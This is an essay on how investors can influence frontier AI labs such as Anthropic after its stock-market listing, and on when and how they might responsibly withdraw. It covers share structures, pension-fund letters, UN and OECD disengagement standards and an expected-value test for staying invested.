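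A fairly small pension fund could sue Anthropic's directors over a reckless model release, even though it couldn't outvote them. It would probably struggle to win, because Delaware law protects directors who are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and reach a judgement that a sensible person could approve. A director who released a model after weighing conflicting expert advice could easily meet that test. The lawsuit might still force the company to explain its decision, but it wouldn't let the fund decide when to release the model.

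Shareholders can also speak at meetings, publish criticism and sell. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". An investor who sells Class A shares in objection to Anthropic's conduct therefore gives up very little formal power. A less concerned buyer will inherit the seller's votes, but that hardly matters here. Selling matters much more when the investor has access to the co-founders, because the buyer won't inherit that access.

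### Protection from investors, or from everyone?

Anthropic says in the prospectus that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust was designed so that directors would balance profit against the public interest when their decisions could affect people far beyond the company. Anthropic wants the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. On this reading, taking power away from investors is a safety measure, because investors with enough votes could replace a board that delayed a profitable model.

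People worried about Anthropic once feared that investors had too much power over its Long-Term Benefit Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust in the company's charter, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust's unpublished agreement.

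The listing appears to have given this power to different people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the co-founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is better protected from profit-seeking investors than its critics feared, but much less protected from the people who run the company. Those people have most of their wealth in its shares, although the co-founders have promised to give away most of theirs.

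The new structure also denies investors who want more caution an effective vote against Anthropic's leaders, even if they own shares for decades. Wei Dai had such concerns in 2021, when he refused to invest partly because he doubted that the leaders would be careful enough. The trust could still replace most of the board, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks well suited to corporate governance rather than AI safety. One of its five seats is empty, and the others are held by Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are accomplished and have no financial stake in Anthropic, but none became known for work on AI safety.

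How well these arrangements protect the public depends on whether shareholders or co-founders are more likely to push for recklessness. Weakening shareholders' votes makes the company safer if most of them want faster releases and the co-founders remain careful. But if the co-founders become less careful, outside investors cannot outvote them. Tallinn could reasonably have preferred this structure to one in which ordinary funds controlled the board, even though it leaves him with little formal influence.

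Investors who dislike the structure have few alternatives among big technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The unequal votes may not have caused the higher returns, since successful founders may be better placed to demand control. Still, a fund manager who refused to buy such companies would have had trouble explaining the lower returns to clients.

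### The Comptroller's letter

New York City's Comptroller, Mark Levine, tried to influence Anthropic just before it listed. He oversees pension funds that managed $330 billion at the end of August 2026 and provide benefits to more than 750,000 people. On 15 October, newspapers reported that he had written to Dario Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development.

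Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Levine wrote in the letter that Anthropic should show the same prudence about when it listed. He said the company should concentrate on these risks "instead of proceeding headlong with its IPO", according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. He also warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

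Levine had almost no formal power over the company. The city's pension funds had about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic through private equity funds, which was about 0.002 percent of their assets and, at the later listing price, about 0.0005 percent of Anthropic. He also couldn't threaten not to invest, because the pension funds follow the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, and would buy Anthropic when it joined the index. A spokesperson for Levine told the news agency AFP that the funds would "automatically become long-term investors", as Daily Sabah reported.

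This makes the letter more reasonable than the small stake suggests. The city's pensioners were going to own a piece of Anthropic whatever Levine wanted, so he had reason to care what kind of company it would be. But this also meant Anthropic knew the pension funds' money would come anyway. The company already had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it did not urgently need theirs.

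Anthropic replied to Levine, opening a line of communication by 16 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), which relayed a post on X. There is no public record of what they discussed or of any concession. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, five weeks after news of the letter.

On the day newspapers reported the letter, Anthropic also announced that it was giving METR, which evaluates frontier models, the same kind of access to its systems as its staff have. A worried pension fund might want that sort of outside check, but Levine can't claim credit for it, because Amodei had promised a month earlier to let in independent evaluators.

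SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, tried another way to delay the listing. On 21 October it wrote to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, three of the banks arranging the sale, and asked them to postpone it. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the group urged investors on 10 November to be cautious. The banks went ahead. They had a strong financial reason to, because they earn their fees when a sale is completed.

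### SpaceX didn't answer

Levine had already tried to change the terms of another AI company's listing. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026. In May, Levine, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli and Marcie Frost, who runs the California pension fund CalPERS, wrote to SpaceX's executives. The three represented more than $1 trillion of investments.

They objected to reported plans that would give Elon Musk special shares with extra votes forever and an effective veto over his own dismissal. SpaceX also planned to make shareholders settle claims through private arbitration rather than in court. NYC Comptroller (2026) lists what the three wanted instead:

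- one vote for each share, or an expiry date for the extra votes
- a board with an independent majority
- different people as chair and chief executive
- no compulsory arbitration
- an independent committee to review deals between SpaceX and Musk's other companies

They also asked for a meeting. Levine said SpaceX had not answered by early June, almost three weeks after it published its prospectus (Bloomberg, 2026). The company later raised $75 billion, with Musk still in control.

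The letter is useful evidence about investors' bargaining power, though it wasn't about AI safety. Three of the country's best-known public pension officials made detailed requests that many large investors support, and they made them before the sale, when a company should care most about what buyers think. SpaceX could ignore them because enough other people wanted the shares. None of the requests would have required xAI to test a model or delay a release, but an independent board might have made it easier for someone to ask for that later.

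Levine didn't threaten to boycott SpaceX. He said his pension funds had only ever excluded whole sectors, so blacklisting one company would be "unprecedented" and "not simple". He planned to push for better governance as a shareholder instead. That will be difficult because Musk can outvote all the other shareholders. SpaceX's managers also had reason to expect that New York would own the shares whatever they did.

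Anthropic treated Levine better than SpaceX had, contacting him within about a day. Its leaders had publicly asked for the kind of scrutiny he was offering, so ignoring him would have embarrassed them. But both companies went public without making any change that he could point to.

### Shareholder proposals at the technology giants

Investors have had more opportunities to vote on AI at companies that went public years ago. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all develop AI or invest in labs, and their shareholders can put proposals to the annual meeting. Most such proposals are advisory, so the board can legally ignore even one that wins a majority, though directors who do so may lose votes at the next election.

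In December 2023, about 21 percent of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Similar proposals received about 17 or 18 percent at Alphabet and Meta in 2024. A proposal for Amazon to create a board committee to oversee AI received about 10 percent. In December 2024, a little over a third of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on where the company gets the data to train its models.

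Some of these results understate support among investors other than the founders. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes at Meta. If he opposed the misinformation proposal, the 17 percent in favour came from the 39 percent of votes he didn't control, so more than two-fifths of those votes supported it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half of its votes. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, so the low support there is harder to attribute to share structure.

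The proposals asked only for reports on misinformation and data rights, which wouldn't slow the development of more capable models. Even so, none won a majority. An investor who wanted Microsoft to stop supplying computing power for the largest training runs would be asking for much more, and should expect much less support.

In the latest proposals, for the 2027 meetings, SOC Investment Group has asked Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and the data-centre company Oracle to disclose how much revenue their AI products earn and how much they would need to earn for a competitive return. It argues that the companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars without telling shareholders either figure. Shareholders haven't voted on these proposals yet.

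If the companies had to publish disappointing returns, shareholders might press them to build fewer data centres, which could slow the labs that rely on those centres. SOC recognises that AI may pose existential risks, so its members might welcome a slowdown. But good returns would give the companies a reason to spend even more, so anyone who supports the proposals in order to slow AI is relying on the returns being poor.

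### Which way most investors push

Giving investors more power over AI labs would make the labs more careful only if most investors want more care. Share prices on 14 September 2026 suggest that many don't, or at least that they expect it to lose them money. That was the first trading day after Amodei called for a slower pace and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The Straits Times reported that an index of American chip companies fell 6 percent that day, Nvidia 3.5 percent, and ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for chip factories, 6.7 percent.

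Other news may have contributed to the selling. Altman had also ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, and investors were already uneasy about high interest rates and AI companies' debts. Amodei had warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so some people may have sold because they feared an accident rather than caution.

But the losses fit a fear of lower spending better. Bloom Energy, which sells power systems to data centres, fell 8.9 percent, and GE Vernova, which makes turbines and other power equipment, fell 7.6 percent. Fewer data centres would hurt a turbine maker more than a software company, but a rogue AI agent wouldn't obviously do so.

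We can't infer from one day's trading how investors would vote. A shareholder may sell because a slowdown will cut profits and still think the slowdown is a good idea. Economic models of shareholder voting attribute this mix of motives to small investors. The fall in share prices does show that slowing down could cost managers money, because many of them are paid partly in shares.

Professional investors seem to spend little time on the worst risks of AI. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, told Axios that clients don't ask "does this company end civilization?" Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors focused on how much revenue the labs could earn. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* also reports that some investors saw warnings about AI as good for sales, since governments and companies would have to buy AI to defend themselves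 against AI.

Investors do worry about smaller failures. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, was much more concerned about a security or operational failure than about human extinction. His example was CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company whose share price fell sharply after it released a faulty software update in 2024. A safety-minded investor could probably find allies like Malek for requests that protect a lab's value, such as stronger defences against hackers or more testing before a release. They would have little reason to support a long pause in training, because it would cost money straight away and protect them from a disaster they don't expect.

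The investors with the most influence may have even less reason to want a pause. Nvidia, Amazon and Google earn money when Anthropic buys more chips or computing capacity, so a slowdown could cost them money as suppliers as well as shareholders. Companies that borrowed to build data centres would still owe the money. A strategic investor might support a pause if it thought Anthropic's models threatened its own business, or if its managers were frightened enough, but it ordinarily benefits commercially from growth.

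On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Buyers had just paid more for the shares than the company first asked. Perhaps they believed him and thought careful development would be profitable. They may also have noticed, as Mowshowitz did in the prospectus, that Anthropic intends to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI before its rivals do.

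## When leaving becomes a duty

An investor whose requests for caution keep failing has to decide how long to continue making them. Businesses have faced similar decisions about suppliers that use forced labour and customers that commit war crimes, and international bodies have written standards for such decisions. These standards concern human rights and ethics in general, so applying them to an AI lab takes some interpretation.

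### Use influence, build more, then consider leaving

The best-known standard is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN's Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles aren't legally binding. Under Principle 19, what a business should do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes, it should stop and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm. Leverage here means the ability to change the conduct of whoever is responsible. A business that hasn't contributed may still be directly linked to the harm by a business relationship, such as owning shares in the company responsible. It should then consider how much leverage it has, how much it needs the relationship, how severe the harm is, and whether leaving would itself cause harm.

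The UN's commentary on Principle 19 also says that a business with leverage should use it, and that one with too little should try to get more, perhaps by offering the other company an incentive or working with others. If that fails, the business should consider ending the relationship, after a credible assessment of the harm that leaving might do. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the business needs to see a change. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it has to accept any reputational, financial or legal consequences.

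In 2017 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explained how its own, similar guidelines apply to institutional investors. It thinks a minority shareholder will rarely contribute to a company's abuses, because a contribution has to be substantial. This fits a pension fund that owns some Microsoft shares, but it fits less well for an investor that leads a new lab's first funding round or builds its data centres, since the OECD also counts substantial help that "facilitates" another's harm as a contribution. If the lab's work is harmful, such an investor should both ask the lab to behave better and stop helping it.

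A United Nations working group warned in 2024 that investors who fail to use their leverage while harm is ongoing could, in some cases, be contributing to the harm rather than only directly linked to it.

The OECD is stricter with influential investors than with weak ones. An investor that has leverage, doesn't depend on the company and still fails to reduce the harm should "take steps to end the relationship", while an investor without leverage need only consider ending it. So Amazon or Google would have less excuse than a small fund for staying in a lab that ignored them. The big cloud companies may also struggle to argue that they depend on the labs whose models they sell, because they build models of their own and the UN treats a relationship as crucial only if it provides something essential that the business can't reasonably get elsewhere.

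The OECD's *Responsible Disengagement* (2017) gives three grounds for leaving: attempts to reduce the harm have failed, the business thinks they can't succeed, or the harm is too severe. An investor who believed Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade could sell on grounds of severity without first trying to engage with the lab. But the OECD accepts that staying can be appropriate if the investor keeps accounting for its efforts to reduce the harm, so its guidelines would allow that investor to leave but not clearly require it.

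Following a share index doesn't fully excuse an investor for staying. The OECD suggests that when the harm is severe, index investors should consider moving to a tailored index that leaves the company out. New York City's pension funds, which follow an index that would include Anthropic, could at least look into this. In the meantime, they can also raise concerns, as Comptroller Mark Levine did in early 2026 when he asked the software company Palantir for an independent human rights inquiry into its work for US immigration authorities. The city's funds held all of their $457 million of Palantir shares through index managers, according to Top1000funds' *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry*.

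Engagement and divestment can work together. In 2016, a Dutch government office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines reported on Mylan, a drug company whose product was linked to lethal injections in American prisons. The office concluded that dialogue with investors and the departure of some of them both seemed to have helped improve the company's conduct.

Neither the UN nor the OECD settles whether building a frontier model is wrong. Beating factory workers is plainly abuse, but a lab's model may never hurt anyone. The UN principles do cover potential harm, and under Principle 24 businesses should first address the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable. Human extinction would be the most severe harm and could not be repaired. An investor who takes the risk seriously therefore has reason to act quickly, but still has to decide how likely a catastrophe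 must be before it leaves.

### Norway suspends its exclusion rules

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, used to have a firmer rule. Since 2004 it has had guidelines for excluding companies on ethical grounds (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *Ethical guidelines*). An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies, and the central bank's board decided whether to sell. The board could exclude a company for its products, such as nuclear weapons or tobacco, or for its conduct.

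The test for excluding a company over its conduct was whether there was an unacceptable risk that it was contributing to serious ethical violations. Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament* reports that the board considered how likely future violations were, how severe and widespread they would be, and how the company was connected to them. This test suits AI better than one that requires past victims. The grounds for exclusion also didn't include whether selling its shares would change the company.

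In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions from the country's wealth fund. The US government had protested after the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel used in Gaza and the West Bank. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg gave parliament a different reason for the suspension. HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice ale fondului* reports him saying that seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, made up 16 percent of the fund's shares, and that the rules might one day stop it from owning the biggest companies in the world. A Socialist Left member of parliament blamed fear of Donald Trump's reaction. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reports that the government denied making the decision out of worry about upsetting the United States.

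The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the old lists of products and conduct, but the Council now uses them only to identify companies that the fund might press as a shareholder. The Council no longer publishes these assessments, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*. By mid-October 2026, the fund had made no ethical divestments since the suspension.

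The government plans to propose permanent rules in spring 2027. According to a report for Norway's trade union confederation (LO, 2026), Stoltenberg has told the confederation that the government will base them on the UN and OECD standards. Selling could then become a last resort in Norway too.

Several of the companies that Stoltenberg was reluctant to lose during the Caterpillar dispute also fund and supply frontier AI labs, though the dispute itself was not about AI. An exit rule is hardest to keep when the company has become a large part of the market. Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price, is already close to that position. Investors who want a binding rule should adopt it, and limit their stake, before they come to depend on the company.

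### Leon Sullivan's deadline

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, pressed companies from inside and then publicly gave up on them. He joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and soon urged its shareholders to vote for leaving South Africa, but they overwhelmingly voted against it. In 1977 he published the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for American companies there. Companies that signed promised to desegregate their workplaces, give equal pay for equal work, train and promote black employees, and help with needs such as housing and schooling. Twelve companies signed at first, and more than 100 had joined by the mid-1980s. A consulting firm graded their progress.

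The code improved conditions for some workers, but American companies employed only a small part of South Africa's workforce, and apartheid continued. Critics said that the code gave companies a respectable reason to stay. Sullivan gradually asked more of the companies, including opposition to the apartheid laws themselves. In May 1985 he announced that if apartheid hadn't ended within two years, he would call on the companies to leave. In June 1987 he did, giving them nine months to withdraw and asking the US government for a trade embargo.

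Some companies, including GM, had left or begun to leave before Sullivan's call, and many others stayed after it. South Africa repealed its main apartheid laws in 1991, after years of protests, strikes, sanctions and financial trouble, and nobody can separate Sullivan's contribution from the effects of these other pressures.

Anyone could see whether apartheid had ended, so companies couldn't satisfy his deadline with another progress report. But they couldn't abolish apartheid on their own, just as one lab can't end the AI race. An investor should therefore set a lab a deadline for something the lab controls, such as letting outsiders test its next model. The investor could set a second deadline for an industry-wide change, such as a binding law on frontier training, and stop funding every lab if governments miss it.

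Sullivan also waited ten years after writing the code before telling companies to leave. Anthropic went from its first large funding round to its stock-market listing in little more than half that time, so an equally patient AI investor could easily act too late.

### Weighing influence against harm

A deadline stops an investor from waiting forever, but doesn't show whether it should have stayed at all. If only consequences matter, staying is defensible when

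p × b > (1 − r) × m + s

Here p is the chance that the investor's influence changes a decision, and b is the harm this prevents. The harm of staying depends on m, the harm the investor's money does; r, the share of that money others would replace; and s, the harm of lending approval to the lab. The term p should count only influence the investor would lose by leaving, since a former shareholder can still criticise the lab or talk to regulators. If a public departure would warn other people, s should include the loss of that warning.

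The table gives two invented cases in which staying means supplying something new. The early backer would put $10 million into the lab's next funding round, and the supplier would sign another contract for computing power. For the supplier, r and m therefore refer to computing power. One unit of harm is a one-in-a-million chance of global catastrophe.

| Invented quantity | Small early backer | Computing supplier |
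|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing a decision (p) | 1% | 10% |
| Harm this would prevent (b) | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected benefit of staying** | **1** | **10** |
| Share that others would replace (r) | 95% | 60% |
| Harm done by the money or computing power (m) | 4 | 50 |
| Harm of lending approval (s) | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Expected harm of staying** | **0.7** | **21** |

The early backer should stay, and the supplier should refuse the contract. The supplier has ten times as much influence as the backer, but its computing power is much harder to replace than the backer's money. If others would replace more than 82 percent of that computing power, signing would become defensible. The supplier could also try to raise p, the chance of changing the lab's decision, by making the contract conditional on outside testing. With the other numbers unchanged, p would need to be at least 21 percent.

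The backer's result would reverse if its chance of changing a decision were 0.6 percent instead of 1 percent, because the benefit would be 0.6, less than the harm of 0.7. The backer could still keep its old shares while declining the new round. Holding old shares gives the lab no money, so the only harm left would be the 0.5 from lending approval. This compromise works only if the backer keeps its access after declining the round.

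### When tiny chances decide everything

An investor can make almost any stake look justified by imagining one enormous success. Suppose the investor claims a 1 in 10,000 chance of persuading the lab to avoid a fatal mistake, and avoiding it would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. That chance is worth 5 units, seven times the harm of staying. But if the true chance is 1 in 100,000, it is worth only 0.5 units, which is less than the harm of staying, and the investor should leave.

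No investor can use experience to tell these chances apart. Thirty independent failures in a row would be reasonable evidence that the chance of success is below about 10 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures in a row, and an investor may get only a few serious opportunities to influence a lab.

The same argument works in reverse. The backer's money might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping the lab make the fatal mistake sooner, before anyone knows how to prevent it. If that added five percentage points to the risk, it would cancel the whole benefit. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises Blaise Pascal an astronomical reward for his wallet. Pascal hands it over because he can't be certain the mugger is lying.

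An investor can also keep saying that its influence is about to pay off. It can say that it lost the argument over this model, but that its patience has earned it a hearing on the next one, which will be more dangerous. By this reasoning, p never falls and b keeps rising. The investor is sometimes right, because people do build trust over years, but repeated failure should still count as evidence against its claim.

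Suppose an investor thinks the lab's managers are equally likely to be open to persuasion or not, and that they will accept 20 percent of the investor's requests if they are and 1 percent if they aren't. The investor should start by giving each request about a 10 percent chance of success. After ten refusals, it should lower that estimate to about 3 percent. An investor whose estimate hasn't changed by then should be able to explain why the refusals aren't evidence about its chances.

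A sensible safeguard is to ignore any claimed influence that the investor can't support with a past decision at this lab or a similar one. An investor could then miss a rare chance to prevent a disaster. But without a limit like this, any investor could use the inequality to justify staying in any lab.

### Risks that nobody may finance

Some people would reject the calculation. In their view, a lab may not expose everyone on Earth to a serious risk of death without their agreement, so nobody may fund it. Nobody would let a gambler point a ten-chamber revolver with one bullet in it at a stranger, even if he promised all his winnings to a hospital. This view is close to the idea that complicity means taking part in a wrong, and many exclusion lists work the same way. Norway's fund, for example, excluded makers of cluster bombs without calculating whether owning them might give it useful influence.

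Defenders of the calculation reply that almost everything we do endangers other people a little. Drivers and airlines risk killing strangers, and we accept this because the risk is small and the benefit large. So the prohibition needs a limit, and choosing one seems to require weighing risks against benefits.

But regulators already set such limits without repeating the calculation for every company. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable when an industry imposes it on the public. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade comes to about 1 percent a year, roughly 100 times that limit. Even if five labs shared responsibility for that risk equally, each lab's share would be about 20 times the limit. His estimate is only a personal judgement, and an investor who thinks the risk is one in a million won't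 reach the same conclusion.

A harder objection is that refusing to invest may leave the endangered people worse off. If a careful lab would otherwise lose to a reckless one, people who want to survive might prefer investors to fund the careful lab. Norway is considering a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Stoltenberg asked the commission reviewing the fund's rules to consider whether the weapons' value as a deterrent should count in favour of investing in companies that make them. The Norwegian Red Cross and other groups object that lifting the ban on such investments would legitimise investment in weapons of mass destruction.

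An investor who makes an exception for a careful lab should have independent evidence that the lab is careful. The prohibition on investing is most convincing for someone considering a first investment, because refusing gives up no existing influence. It is least convincing as a reason to sell existing shares, because a sale doesn't take back the money the lab has already spent.

### Which events should end an investor's patience

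An investor can make it harder for itself to keep putting off its exit by deciding in advance which events will make it leave. The most serious is concealment, such as when a lab hides a failed safety test from its directors or gives outside evaluators a safer model than the one it plans to release. The investor can then no longer trust its estimates of influence or harm, because much of its information comes from the lab. It should define concealment narrowly, as misleading people who were entitled to know, because labs have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as instructions for making a weapon.

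Investors may stay in a lab even after its own board accuses its chief executive of dishonesty. When OpenAI's board made that accusation against Sam Altman and removed him in 2023, the company's investors pressed for his return.

Investors can easily recognise a broken safety commitment only if the promise was precise, such as letting outsiders test a model for two months before release. It is hard to show that a lab has broken a vague promise to take safety seriously. A lab can also avoid breaking a precise promise by weakening it first. Investors should therefore judge the lab by the wording that applied when they invested, and treat any weakening as a breach unless independent experts think the new version is at least as safe.

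An investor who loses their vote or their right to information has probably lost influence, even if the lab is no more dangerous than before. Someone who justified a stake by their board seat should reconsider the stake after losing the seat. Losing information can be worse than losing a vote, especially where the share classes let founders outvote everyone else, as they do at Anthropic. An investor who never learns about a dangerous test result can't ask the lab to act on it. An investor who is friends with a founder may stay influential without formal rights, but should be able to name a recent decision they changed.

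An investor can act on a missed deadline without proving bad faith, and can't easily explain the miss away. The Church of England's pension fund sold its Shell shares on this basis. The investor needs to say beforehand what will count as success, or the lab may offer a pilot project on the last day and ask for another year. A deadline can also be too long. If the lab releases a new frontier model every six months, it will release four before a two-year deadline.

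These events justify different responses. Losing important rights is reason enough for an investor to withhold new money until the lab restores them or offers something equally useful. If the lab breaks a commitment, the investor should set a short deadline for fixing the breach. If the lab misses it, or the investor discovers serious concealment, further support becomes very hard to defend. An investor who believes the warnings then has a duty to stop supplying money, computing power and approval. Its duty to sell old shares is weaker, because the sale itself takes nothing from the lab.

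### How to leave an AI lab

The Ethical Trading Initiative, which promotes workers' rights in supply chains, defines responsible disengagement as leaving in a way that identifies, prevents and reduces harm to the people affected. A computing supplier that shut down its servers abruptly could cause such harm by cutting off hospitals that use the lab's models, and perhaps the systems the lab uses to detect misuse. If its contract allows, the supplier could reduce this harm by refusing to provide computing power for new training while continuing to run existing models until customers find an alternative.

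Declining new funding rounds is enough if the investor's only objection is that its money speeds up the lab. If it also objects to lending its name, it would have to say publicly why it declined, because outsiders will still see it on the list of shareholders. Declining also doesn't achieve much if the lab can get all the money it needs on the stock market. A cloud company that refuses to buy more shares but signs a bigger computing contract has hardly left.

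Before selling, investors should normally use any rights they will lose with the shares. They can vote against directors, put questions in writing and ask that the board's minutes record their objections. Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose. An investor in Anthropic could sell most of its holding and keep $2 million worth, enough to preserve its right to sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. Investors should set a date for the sale first, so that using these rights doesn't become another excuse for delay.

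When a director of an American listed company resigns over a disagreement, the company generally has to disclose the disagreement and publish any letter the director sends about it. This gives a director more power to warn people than an ordinary shareholder has. But a director who resigns loses their vote, so they should first consider whether they could win the argument by staying a little longer.

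A public exit usually does more good than a quiet one, because it warns other investors. When Norway's fund sold its shares in a company on ethical grounds, the Council on Ethics used to publish its full reasoning after the sale, often based on months or years of investigation. An investor with a director on the board may have to wait to sell until the important information is public, because insider-trading law can forbid it to sell earlier. Confidentiality agreements may also limit what an investor can reveal, so when it first invests, it should try to negotiate the right to explain a later departure. A quiet exit makes more sense when publicity would expose a whistleblower or a security weakness.

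The choice of buyer matters most at a private lab, where a large stake may carry voting or information rights. On the stock market, the seller usually doesn't know who the buyer is. A worried investor in a private lab could offer the shares to a like-minded fund or a charity, even at a discount, before selling to a competitor or a foreign state. It could also ask the lab to buy them back. A buyback, unlike a sale to another investor, would take money out of the lab, but it would also increase the remaining owners' share of the votes.

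Sellers should also avoid leaving in name only. When GM left South Africa, it sold its business to local managers, who kept making cars to GM's designs under licence. An investor would do much the same if it sold its shares in a lab but kept a contract that paid it more as the lab grew.

Finally, an investor has to decide what to do with its profit. The UN working group describes how the Australia and New Zealand Bank helped finance a sugar refinery in Cambodia. Families had lost their land and homes to the refinery and its plantation. After they complained, the bank paid them damages equal to its profit from the loan. An investor that leaves an AI lab because the lab endangers everyone has no particular group to repay, but it could give the profit to organisations that protect the public from AI and have no stake in the lab.
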